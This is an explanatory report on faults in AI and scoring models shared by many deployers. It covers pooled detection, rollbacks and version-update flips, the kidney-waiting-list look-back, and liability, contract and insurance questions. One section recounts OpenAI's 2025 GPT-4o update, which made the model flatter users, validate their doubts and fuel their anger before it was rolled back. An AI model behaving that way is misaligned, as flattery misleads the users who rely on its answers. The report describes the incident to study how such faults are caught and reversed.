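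A badly designed canary would also have missed the Equifax fault. Because the server used a fixed date, the scores from a frozen file would have jumped at most once, on the first day, and then stayed the same. To catch the fault after that, someone would have had to work out how each score should change as the accounts in the file aged.

Small deployers can pool their figures through a user group, a trade association or a reseller that serves many of them. Fourteen lenders with 40 applications a month each would together receive, within three weeks, the 369 applications needed to detect a rise in refusals from 20% to 26%, just before the Equifax fault ended. They would have to share refusal rates with competitors, though, and a contract with the vendor may restrict what they can say about its product. Credit unions in dispute with Fiserv have found one another partly through a shared lawyer,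 which is slow and expensive.

Regulators hear from people no deployer would think to ask. In the example of 1,000 lenders, the fault causes 2,400 wrong refusals a month. If 1% of those people complain, the regulator receives 24 complaints, probably about 24 different lenders. None of the complainants knows which vendor supplied the score, so the complaints look unrelated. The regulator could see the connection only if lenders had to record the vendor and model version behind each refusal and it could sort complaints by them. With such records, regulators might have found the wrong World-Check entries years earlier, since several people and charities lost bank accounts at about the same time.

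Research groups or non-profits tend to run incident databases, which collect accounts of harm from AI systems, usually from press reports. These databases help people recognise kinds of failure that have happened before, but they are too slow to detect new ones. The trade press reported the Equifax fault seven weeks after it was fixed, so a database that relied on the press could not have warned any lender in time.

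In coordinated flaw disclosure, a practice from computer security, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor gets a set time to fix it, and then the finder or the vendor publishes the details. For a shared model, the report should also reach the other deployers, and sometimes other vendors whose products contain the same part. The vendor usually runs the reporting channel, though an independent body could receive the reports and pass them on.

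This method suits flaws that an outsider can reproduce. A car dealer who noticed that TransUnion's alert had matched a customer to a terrorist with a different date of birth could have reported the mismatch in 2011, and the report would have helped every other dealer and landlord who bought the alerts. The Equifax error was harder for outsiders to report. A lender that thought a score was too low could ask the bureau to check it, but the lender had no correct score to put in a report.

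## Stopping the faulty version and redoing its decisions

A company that finds a fault in a shared model can respond in four ways. A rollback replaces the faulty version with an earlier one. A patch corrects the fault in the current version. A temporary rule leaves the model running but changes its instructions or what a deployer does with its output. A shutdown takes the model out of use until somebody repairs it.

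Rolling back to an earlier version is usually the fastest way to stop a faulty one, because nobody has to understand the fault first. But the vendor must have kept a version without the fault and still be able to supply it with data. A patch takes at least as long as the diagnosis. At Equifax, 15 days passed between the start of the investigation and the first partial fix.

A temporary rule can protect people in the meantime. Suppose a fault lowers every score by 25 points, and a lender with a cut-off of 640 sends everyone who scores 615 to 639 to a member of staff. If correct scores follow a bell curve with an average of 707 and a standard deviation of 80, about 10% of applicants would get a faulty score in that range. A lender with 40 applications a month would have about four to review, all of whom would otherwise have been wrongly refused. The lender must know the size of the error to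 set the range, though. The Equifax errors went in both directions and varied from person to person, so no single range would have caught them all.

Any deployer can stop using a model for its own customers. A lender that receives 40 applications a month, or about two each working day, could have staff assess them by hand if they still know how. An online shop with thousands of orders a day could not replace its fraud tool with manual checks.

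### OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, as a temporary rule. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

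The rollback was quick because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version. Users didn't have to do anything. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because the rollback removed all the changes, OpenAI didn't first have to work out which ones mattered, as it would have for a patch.

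Finding the fault took longer than rolling back the update. OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, and the company had no test for flattery at launch. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It also had not told users about the update in advance, so those who noticed a difference had no announcement to check it against.

### CrowdStrike withdraws a file in 78 minutes

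CrowdStrike sells security software that customers install on their own computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew the file at 05:27. Computers that came online after that were safe. But Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file had already reached about 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines.

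Withdrawing the file did not repair those machines. Staff had to start each one in Windows' safe mode or from separate boot media, such as a USB stick, and some encrypted machines also needed a recovery key, according to Microsoft's instructions. The airline Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, its chief executive said in OPB's *Delta's CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). At ten minutes each, that would take about 6,700 hours. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the fault, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

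Version pinning, a deployer's choice to stay on a fixed version, did not protect CrowdStrike's customers from the faulty file. They could keep their machines one or two releases behind the latest version of its program, but the file came through a separate channel for rapid updates, which that setting did not control. CrowdStrike promised to release such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and to let customers choose when and where to receive them.

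The same gap can exist in credit scoring. A lender may keep using one version of a scoring formula while the bureau continues to update the code that prepares the formula's inputs. The Equifax fault was in that code, so a lender using an old formula could still have received a wrong score.

A faulty scoring model installed on deployers' machines would probably take even longer to remove, because deployers would notice a crashed computer but would have no reason to repair the model until the vendor contacted them.

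### Where a fix fails to arrive

The vendor's control over a fix depends on how the model reached the deployer.

| Route | What the vendor can do | What the deployer can do | Where the fix can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score bought per query | Roll back or patch its own server | Stop buying, use another score, or review cases near the cut-off | Wrong scores already stored in deployers' systems |
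| Hosted service | Roll back or patch its own server | Switch the tool off or change the cut-off | Deployers pinned to a version that the vendor has not corrected |
| Installed software | Publish a corrected release | Install the correction or go back to an earlier release | Copies that nobody updates |
| Model adapted by a reseller | Correct the base model and tell the reseller | Ask the reseller for a corrected product, or stop using it | The reseller's product still contains the old base model |
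| Downloaded weights | Post a corrected file and a warning | Replace the file | Copies whose owners never see the warning |

A deployer that pins its model to one version avoids faults the vendor introduces later, but keeps any fault already in that version. If the vendor corrects only the newest release, the deployer has to accept all the other changes in that release to get the correction. The vendor could patch each old version instead, but if customers use ten versions, it would have to build and test ten patches.

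Fixing an adapted model takes an extra step. For example, a reseller might train a vendor's general model further on tenants' payment records. When the vendor corrects the general model, the reseller has to repeat that training on the corrected version and test the result. Until then, landlords who use the reseller's product are still using the faulty version.

A deployer that uses downloaded weights has one advantage. If it kept its previous file, it can switch back immediately without anyone's help.

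### A repaired model is a new model for each deployer

A lender chooses its cut-off to suit the scores it receives. Suppose the lender above normally refuses 20% of applicants at a cut-off of 640, and the 25-point fault raises that to 30%. The manager doesn't know about the fault but sees too many refusals, and lowers the cut-off to 615, which brings the rate back to 20%. When the vendor repairs the model, every score rises by 25 points. With the cut-off still at 615, the lender refuses only 12% and approves about three people a month whom it would normally have refused. The repair has caused a new error that the vendor cannot see.

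Even a lender that never moved its cut-off may have to reset it, because a patched model rarely gives the same scores as the version before the fault. If the new scores are 10 points higher on average, a cut-off of 640 refuses 17% of applicants instead of 20%. The lender would have to raise the cut-off to 650 to keep refusing 20%. Before doing so, it should check whether the patched model scores the extra approved applicants too high or the old model scored them too low.

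A repaired model can be better overall and still get wrong some decisions that the faulty version got right. A vendor could look for these by running the same set of, say, 100,000 decisions through both versions and comparing the results.

| | Right with the repaired version | Wrong with the repaired version | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right with the faulty version | 93,500 | 1,500 | 95,000 |
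| Wrong with the faulty version | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 96,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |

The repair cuts errors from 5,000 to 4,000, but 1,500 people whom the faulty version would have judged correctly now get the wrong decision. Researchers call these cases negative flips. The repair may also not reduce errors for every deployer. If the decisions came from 1,000 lenders with 100 applicants each, and the changes were spread among them at random, about 22% of the lenders would have more errors after the repair than before.

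Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found many such flips when they compared old and new versions of freely downloadable language models on the same questions. Qwen 3 answered about 63 more of 3,000 hard multiple-choice questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 did, a gain of 2.1 percentage points. But it gave wrong answers to 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly, so it must have corrected about 428 others. Most of the flips were on questions where the old model had not been confident. On simple maths problems, only 31 of the 1,196 answers that had been correct became wrong after the same update.

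The effect of an update can also depend on how a deployer uses the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how well a passage answers a search query, keeping the instructions unchanged between versions, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. With simple instructions, the share of matching grades fell from about 58% with GPT-4o Mini to about 37% with GPT-5 Mini. With a more structured method, the same update slightly improved the results.

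With the simple instructions, that update turned 28.0% of the grades from right to wrong. The paper's accuracy figures are only possible if this is a share of all grades, although the paper describes it as a share of the older model's correct grades. If it is a share of all grades, the new model got wrong nearly half of the grades that the old one had got right. Updating Google's Gemini Flash Lite from version 3.1 to 3.5 improved accuracy but still turned 5.7% of the grades from right to wrong.

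Rollbacks cause flips too, because the old version brings back the errors that the new one had corrected. With the simple instructions, moving from version 3 to 3.1 of Meta's Llama model broke 6.7% of grades, and going back broke 21.8%. A rollback is still a good emergency measure, but if the faulty version also contained improvements, the vendor should restore them once it has removed the fault.

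These are general language models doing new tasks, and a small correction to a credit formula should change far fewer decisions. The most recent minor update in the Gemini Flash series broke only 2.3% of grades. Still, a lender can't tell from the vendor's overall accuracy which of its decisions will change. Yu and colleagues recommend checking the model against human judgements at every update. The closest equivalent for a lender is to get old and new scores for its recent applicants from the vendor, reset the cut-off and review each decision that changes.

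Vendors can also train a new version to flip fewer answers from right to wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists the main methods, such as training the new model to imitate the old one, combining several models, or keeping the old model running and choosing between the two answers case by case. Sheng and Lu tried a form of the last method, sending the old model the 10% of questions most likely to flip. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one of three tests and barely changed in the other two, because the old model also got wrong some questions that the new one got right. After a fault, this method makes sense only if the old model is the last sound version.

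### The records a look-back needs

Stopping a faulty model protects future applicants but doesn't help people it has already misjudged. A look-back is a review of past decisions to find and correct those the faulty version got wrong. It needs six kinds of record for each decision.

| Record | Why the review needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs as they stood that day | A credit file changes, so today's file would give a different score |
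| Model version | To separate decisions made with the faulty version from the rest |
| Score | To measure the error and find out which decisions used it |
| Cut-off that day | To tell whether the corrected score would have passed |
| Decision, with any other reasons | An applicant may have failed a separate check, such as one on income |
| Contact details | To tell the person about the mistake |

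Suppose that for three weeks a lender with a cut-off of 660 bought scores that were 25 points too low. It would have wrongly refused applicants with true scores from 660 to 684, which were recorded as 635 to 659. If it received 28 applications in that time, with the same spread of scores as before, it would have refused about eleven, about three of them wrongly.

The review then goes as follows.

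1. The lender lists every application it refused during the three weeks, with the recorded score.
2. The vendor recalculates each score from the inputs it saved at the time.
3. The lender compares each corrected score with the cut-off of 660.
4. Staff remove anyone whom the lender refused for another reason.
5. The lender writes to the rest and reopens their applications.

Firms can easily lose the record of the cut-off they used. If the lender raised it from 660 to 670 a month later and kept only the new figure, reviewers would treat people with true scores from 660 to 669 as correctly refused, and would miss nearly two in five of the people they should have found. Firms also have little use for the files of people they turned away and may delete those files early, partly because data-protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary.

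If the size of the error varies from person to person, the lender can't use the recorded scores to identify which decisions were probably affected. The vendor has to recalculate every score from the period, which costs little if it kept the inputs but is otherwise impossible. If the error came from gradual drift, someone also has to choose how far back to go.

### Refunding a price and reopening a refusal

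A price error is the easier kind to correct, because the borrower has the loan and the lender can work out what it should have cost. Suppose a wrong score led a lender to charge 9% instead of 7% on a £10,000 car loan over five years. The monthly payment is £207.58 instead of £198.01. If the lender finds the error after two years, it owes the borrower about £230 in overpayments. It also has to take about £115 off the remaining balance, because less of each payment went towards the debt at the higher rate. The borrower then pays £198.01 a month for the last three years and, apart from interest on the refund, ends up where they would have been at the correct rate.

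There is no such calculation for a refusal, and Equifax's reimbursement offer did nothing for refused applicants. The applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, or gone without the car and lost a job that required one. Automatically approving the old application could also do harm, because an applicant who has lost income since may no longer be able to afford the loan. A lender can offer a new assessment with the corrected score and keep the original interest rate open for those who still qualify.

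Redoing some decisions would also harm a third person. A landlord who wrongly rejected an applicant has usually let the flat to somebody else, and would have to evict the new tenant to reverse the decision. The landlord can offer the applicant the next suitable flat, but a small landlord may not have one for years.

The lender and vendor also have to correct any records through which the refusal could affect later decisions, such as a fraud tool's count of recent refusals or the training data for the vendor's next version.

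### The kidney waiting list

The strongest precedent for a look-back comes from American medicine. Doctors use a formula based on a blood test to estimate how well kidneys filter waste. From 1999 the standard formula raised the result for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the increase was 21% at first and 16% in a later version.

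US patients can start building up waiting time for a donated kidney when their kidney function result falls to 20 millilitres a minute, or when they begin dialysis. Waiting time largely decides who gets the next kidney. The adjustment raised Black patients' results by 16%, so their unadjusted result had to fall to about 17 to meet the threshold. A Black patient with an unadjusted result of 19 would have had an adjusted result of 22 and not qualified.

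Every hospital's software applied the formula as written. The bias was in the formula itself, so returning to an earlier version of the software would not have helped. Two professional bodies first had to agree on what a correct result was, and their task force recommended a formula without race in 2021. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, required hospitals to use race-neutral formulas from July 2022. That stopped the error in new decisions but did not correct the waiting times of people already on the list. Martha Pavlakis, a former chair of the network's kidney committee, told PBS that those people could not just be left behind.

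The board approved a look-back on 5 December 2022. It took effect on 5 January 2023, and transplant programmes had until 3 January 2024 to finish, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Each programme had to:

1. tell every kidney candidate, of any race, about the review;
2. search each Black candidate's records for a result that was above 20 with the race adjustment and 20 or below without it;
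3. send the evidence to OPTN, with a doctor's signature, so that OPTN could correct the waiting time;
4. tell every candidate the outcome;
5. submit a signed statement that it had done all this.

OPTN gave the programmes a list of their Black candidates, which saved them from building one. It also planned to refer any non-compliant programme to a committee that could decide on further action, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

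| Date | Waiting times corrected | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 July 2023 | 6,103 | Howell |
| Mid-March 2024 | 14,280 | ABC News |
| June 2025 | 21,119 | HealthDay |

The July 2023 count comes from *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023). By then, halfway to the deadline, only 12 of 232 programmes had submitted their statement. The March 2024 count comes from ABC News' *New race-neutral kidney evaluation moves thousands of Black patients up transplant waitlist*. The total continued to rise after the deadline partly because OPTN still requires programmes to check each newly registered candidate.

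In the latest count, from a study that HealthDay (2026) summarised, the median correction was 1.7 years. Immediately after the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, and the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. The study compared rates before and after January 2023, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the rise. By June 2025, 7,484 of the people with corrected waiting times had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

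Even so, fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Some had no error to correct, for instance because doctors discovered their kidney disease only after their kidneys had failed. Others lacked the old test results. Obayemi and colleagues followed the 274 Black patients on the waiting list whose cases Northwestern Medicine in Chicago had to review. The hospital corrected the waiting times of 109. It could not find suitable laboratory records for 104, and by the time of the review another 26 had received a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died.

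Staff at Northwestern searched its records by hand, but many patients had had blood tests at other clinics and laboratories. Jesse Schold, who studied the policy nationally, found that the share of candidates with corrections varied between centres. He suggests in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) that patients with better access to care probably also had more old test results. A look-back that relies on individual records may therefore help patients with the worst access to care the least.

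Lenders would find parts of this harder. All 232 programmes used the same threshold of 20, so nobody had to ask each hospital for its cut-off, and one network, OPTN, could give orders to all of them. OPTN could also return what patients had lost, because they were still waiting in a queue it controlled. Lenders have no common queue in which to move a refused applicant up.

The order covered only people registered for a transplant. Patients whose doctors had not referred them because of an inflated result had no waiting time to correct, and could benefit only by getting on the list later.

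## Who is legally responsible and who pays

An applicant harmed by a faulty score can claim against the lender and, in some cases, against the vendor. A lender that has lost money can claim against the vendor. Different laws govern each claim, and most cases so far come from the United States.

### What a lender owes the person it refused

US law generally allows a lender to refuse, by mistake, an applicant who would have repaid, as long as it does not discriminate on a forbidden ground such as race, sex or marital status. The applicant's main right is to an explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must tell a refused applicant the specific main reasons or how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau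 and disclose the score.

The lender must give this explanation even if a vendor built the model and supplied the reasons. A shared error may make the reasons as wrong as the score. For example, if the software is stuck on an old date, the lender might cite too many recent late payments when the payments are no longer recent. Regulation B excuses a lender for an unintended electronic error if it had reasonable procedures to avoid one, but the lender must correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the mistake. This duty does not require the lender to reconsider the loan.

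Chang (2026), in *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model*, warns that a lender whose decision passes through several vendors may be unable to reconstruct why it refused an applicant, especially if the AI can give different outputs for the same input.

### What US bank regulators expect

Three US bank regulators issued new guidance on models on 17 April 2026, replacing a text from 2011. They are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A short section on bought-in models in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that a bank understand the vendor's design, development data and results, have its own staff or an outsider test the model, and keep checking that it remains accurate. If the bank has had the model customised, it should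 document and justify the changes. The regulators accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods.

The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and generally excludes smaller banks unless their models are unusually widespread or complex, or their business goes beyond traditional community banking. In an earlier bulletin, the OCC (2025) told community banks that they need not validate their models every year.

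The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance as OCC 2026-13, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), but the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

The lighter treatment of small banks is defensible. A lender with 40 applications a month would need about nine months to notice a rise in refusals from 20% to 26%, so expecting it to monitor the vendor's accuracy would create paperwork and uncover few errors. But the regulators have not assigned this monitoring to anyone else. They recommend that a bank consider how several of its own models might fail together, but do not mention several banks sharing one faulty model. They define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences,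 and they do not recommend telling the vendor's other customers about a fault or reopening past refusals. The guidance does not cover shops, landlords or lenders that are not banks.

The guidance in OCC 2026-13 sets no requirements for checking vendors' models. The subheading of Barilone (2026), *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You*, an opinion article for companies that collect mortgage payments, wrongly describes the bulletin as raising such requirements. Barilone's warning that these companies remain responsible for a vendor's mistakes is better supported. He also reports that, as of late July, the CFPB had issued no consent orders against them in 2026.

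### When the applicant can sue the vendor

Credit bureaus owe a duty directly to the people they report on. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, they must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and people can dispute errors and sue. The Equifax class action continued under the Act after the negligence claim failed, and Sergio Ramirez also sued TransUnion under it.

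Most other model vendors have no such duty. A company that scores a shop's orders or ranks an employer's CVs usually has no contract with the people it assesses. US courts are also reluctant to make a careless company compensate strangers for purely financial losses. A lawsuit against Eightfold AI may test which vendors have such duties. According to HR Dive (2026), applicants allege that the company gathered unverified information about them without their consent and ranked them by their "likelihood of success". If a court treated such a ranking as a credit-style report, Eightfold would owe applicants much the same duties as a credit bureau.

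Discrimination law offers another route. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers that used its screening software. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies and that all of them rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His complaint also alleges that Workday's tools use pymetrics, the game-based tests in the hiring study described earlier.

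Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination laws covered only employers and employment agencies. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to continue. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she reasoned that the statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and that a company can be an agent if an employer delegates to it a task employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants. She found it irrelevant whether a person or software performs the task.

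Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it do not know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would fail unless the employer knew, so it seemed that nobody would be liable if the vendor were not.

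Her reasoning leaves vendors a possible defence. She relied on the allegation that Workday's software took part in decisions and did not just apply criteria the employers had set. A vendor whose software only returns a score, leaving the employer to choose the cut-off, could argue that its software does not take part in the decision.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other older applicants that they could join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In March 2026 she ruled that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants challenge practices that look neutral but disadvantage older people. Hoff (2026), in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, reports that in June she let the California claims proceed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Workday lost its request for an immediate appeal of the age ruling.

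By September the plaintiffs were seeking a class action (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Judge Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

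Almost any vendor facing a claim over a shared error could use Workday's arguments. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. The three disputed features came from two companies, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. Workday says applicants describe the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the applicants who joined the case.

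That last point may be correct, but applicants could not have known whether an employer had switched on a feature. If the employers and the vendor kept no record of who was scored, the missing records would count against the applicants, who had no part in keeping them.

Private suits like this one matter more now that federal agencies have withdrawn from the area. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, backed Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission and the Justice Department to stop enforcing the law against practices that appear neutral but have unequal effects (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

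Even a complete victory for Mobley would not help everyone a faulty model rejects. Applicants would have no claim under this theory if a coding fault lowered scores at random, regardless of race, sex, age or disability.

### One settlement that reached many landlords

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a three-digit score for rental applicants. Its software compares the score with criteria the landlord has supplied, then recommends approving the application, approving it with conditions or declining it. In 2022 Mary Louis and Monica Douglas sued the company in Massachusetts, alleging that the score discriminated against people who use publicly funded housing vouchers to pay rent, and against Black and Hispanic voucher holders in particular.

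SafeRent argued that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision, but the judge did not accept this as a reason to dismiss the housing discrimination claims (ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*). The company settled before any ruling on whether the score was discriminatory, and it denies wrongdoing. The judge approved the settlement on 20 November 2024, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Cohen Milstein.

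Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent pays up to $2.275 million, of which at most $1.1 million goes to the lawyers. The rest covers administration, payments to the two women for their work on the case, and compensation for voucher holders who were denied housing in Massachusetts because of their scores.

The agreement also required SafeRent to change its product for five years, but not to correct the score. For its model designed for affordable housing, SafeRent must give landlords only the underlying information, without a score or recommendation. For its other models, the landlord must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher before receiving a score. SafeRent may supply a new score for voucher holders only after an agreed outside body has found it valid for them.

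By settling with one vendor, the plaintiffs changed what many landlords receive without suing each of them. Cohen Milstein describes the protection as covering voucher holders in Massachusetts, though the settlement clauses that change the product do not mention a state. However, SafeRent does not have to check the landlords' certificates, and it can still send them an ordinary credit score for a voucher holder. Landlords also do not have to reconsider past refusals.

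The case also shows that affected people are much easier to find when a vendor holds the cut-offs. SafeRent had to extract from its databases the contact details of everyone in Massachusetts whom it had recommended declining or accepting with conditions during the period. Equifax could not have made such a list because it did not hold the cut-offs.

### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's new directive on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software on a device and in the cloud. It treats AI developers, including providers under the EU AI Act, as manufacturers. A person who claims under it has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that companies market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*).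 Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

Several of the rules would work well for a shared error. If a reseller builds a vendor's faulty model into its own product, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from a software update the manufacturer controlled. A contract cannot limit what the injured person receives.

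The directive also makes proof easier. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The preamble adds that a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts apply this to software, one successful claim over a faulty release could help everyone else injured by that release.

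But the rules cover only some kinds of damage, and most losses from a wrong score are not among them.

| Loss caused by a faulty model | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A patient's injury after a shared medical tool recommends the wrong dose | Yes | Personal injury |
| Family photographs that a faulty update deletes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them free | Loss of data not used for work |
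| Medically certified depression after repeated refusals | Possibly | Psychological injury counts, but a court would have to decide that the score was unsafe |
| A refused loan, or one at too high a rate | No | Purely financial loss |
| A rejection because of race | No | Discrimination alone does not qualify |
| A shop's lost orders | No | A company cannot claim, and the loss is purely financial |

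The directive does not cover information or most financial losses. The wrong entry on the Finsbury Park Mosque in the World-Check database would probably count as information, even though banks used software to find it. People and firms whose losses the directive does not cover keep any rights they have under contract law, discrimination law or national negligence rules.

### What the contract leaves the small firm

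A small firm's claim against its vendor depends mainly on their contract. A standard contract for hosted software often contains terms like these.

| Term | Typical content | Effect after a shared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclaimer | The vendor does not promise that results will be correct | A wrong score may not be a breach |
| Exclusion of indirect losses | The vendor does not pay for lost profit | A shop may get nothing for the honest customers it turned away |
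| Liability cap | The vendor's total payment cannot exceed, for example, one year's fees | A firm recovers only part of a large loss |
| Indemnity | One side pays if an outsider sues the other | The deployer may have to cover claims that its own customers bring against the vendor |

Hopkins and colleagues found that small buyers often cannot negotiate such terms. They also have limited legal protection. In the UK, a court can strike down a cap on liability in a company's standard terms if the cap is unreasonable. US courts usually enforce a cap between two businesses unless the vendor's conduct was extreme, such as fraud. A specific promise by the vendor can change the result, so the credit unions suing Fiserv rely on security promises they allege it made.

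Vendors rarely promise to repair past decisions and more often promise that the service will be available. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, but a vendor whose service stayed up could return wrong scores for three weeks without breaking that promise. The vendor has a commercial reason to correct the model for future use, but gains little by recalculating old scores.

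A better contract would require the vendor to report a known fault within a few days, keep its inputs and versions for several years, and recalculate affected scores at its own expense. It would also raise or remove the cap on the vendor's liability for refunds the deployer owes its customers. A single shop paying $100 a month could not get these terms, but a trade association or a reseller negotiating for a thousand shops might.

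### How a $12 million loss goes unclaimed

Suppose a faulty release of a fraud tool costs each of 4,000 shops $3,000 in lost orders, a total of $12 million, and a lawsuit costs $50,000. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a shop that sued alone would lose $47,000 even if it won. None of the shops sues, and the vendor pays nothing.

The calculation changes if the shops join their claims. Suppose a joint case costs $2 million in total and is certain to succeed. The table also includes a cap of $1,200, which is one year's fees at $100 a month.

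| Who sues | Vendor pays | Legal costs | Result for each shop that sues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shop | $3,000 | $50,000 | Loses $47,000 |
| All 4,000 shops | $12 million | $2 million | Gains $2,500 |
| All 4,000 shops, with the cap | $4.8 million | $2 million | Gains $700 |
| 500 shops | $1.5 million | $2 million | Loses $1,000 |

A joint case needs at least 667 shops to break even, or 1,667 with the cap. Each shop must know there was a fault, and it may not.

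Unclaimed losses also weaken the vendor's reason to prevent the next fault. If the chance of a faulty release is 5% a year, the shops' expected loss is $600,000 a year. A testing programme that prevented the fault for $200,000 a year would be well worth the money, but a vendor that expects no claims would gain only protection for its reputation. If a joint case were certain to succeed, the vendor's expected payment under the cap would be $240,000 a year, just enough to justify the tests. If the case had only an even chance of success, the expected payment would be $120,000, and skipping the tests would again be cheaper for the vendor.

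Joining claims is not simple either, because for most class actions over money, US courts require that the questions common to the group outweigh the individual ones. Whether the model was defective is a common question, but each shop's loss depends on its own orders and cut-off. Workday is making a similar argument about its customers' settings.

Many contracts go further and make each customer bring its claim separately before a private arbitrator. In 2013 the US Supreme Court upheld such a clause against merchants who accepted American Express cards. Proving the claim would have cost a merchant at least several hundred thousand dollars, but it could have recovered no more than about $38,500.

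Consumers sometimes have an advantage over small firms. They can recover damages for wilful violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act without proving a loss, as in the Ramirez case, so a lawyer can build a case from thousands of small claims. A shop has no equivalent claim when its fraud tool fails.

### Why simultaneous losses are hard to insure

Insurance works well when a few customers have losses each year and the other customers' premiums pay for them. Suppose an insurer covers the 4,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $3,000 loss from a faulty model. The expected cost is $120,000 a year, or $30 a shop, whether or not the losses are linked.

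The insurer also has to hold money for bad years. If each shop's model failed independently, an extra $57,000 would cover almost any bad year. But if all the shops use one vendor, about once a century they would claim $12 million in a single month, so the insurer would need an extra $11.88 million available at all times.

If that money costs the insurer 8% a year, the extra charge is about $1 per shop in the independent case and $238 in the shared case. Before the insurer's other costs, the premium rises from about $31 to $268 for the same average loss. At that price, a shop could reasonably decide not to buy the insurance.

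An insurer can reduce this problem by covering customers of many different vendors, limiting what it pays for any single event, or buying its own insurance from a larger company. All of these depend on knowing which vendor each customer uses. If the insurer doesn't ask on the application form, it may not find out that 4,000 of its policies cover the same model until the claims arrive.

The vendor could buy one large policy instead. A $5 million policy would cover $1,250 of each shop's $3,000 loss, or less if it also had to cover the vendor's legal costs.

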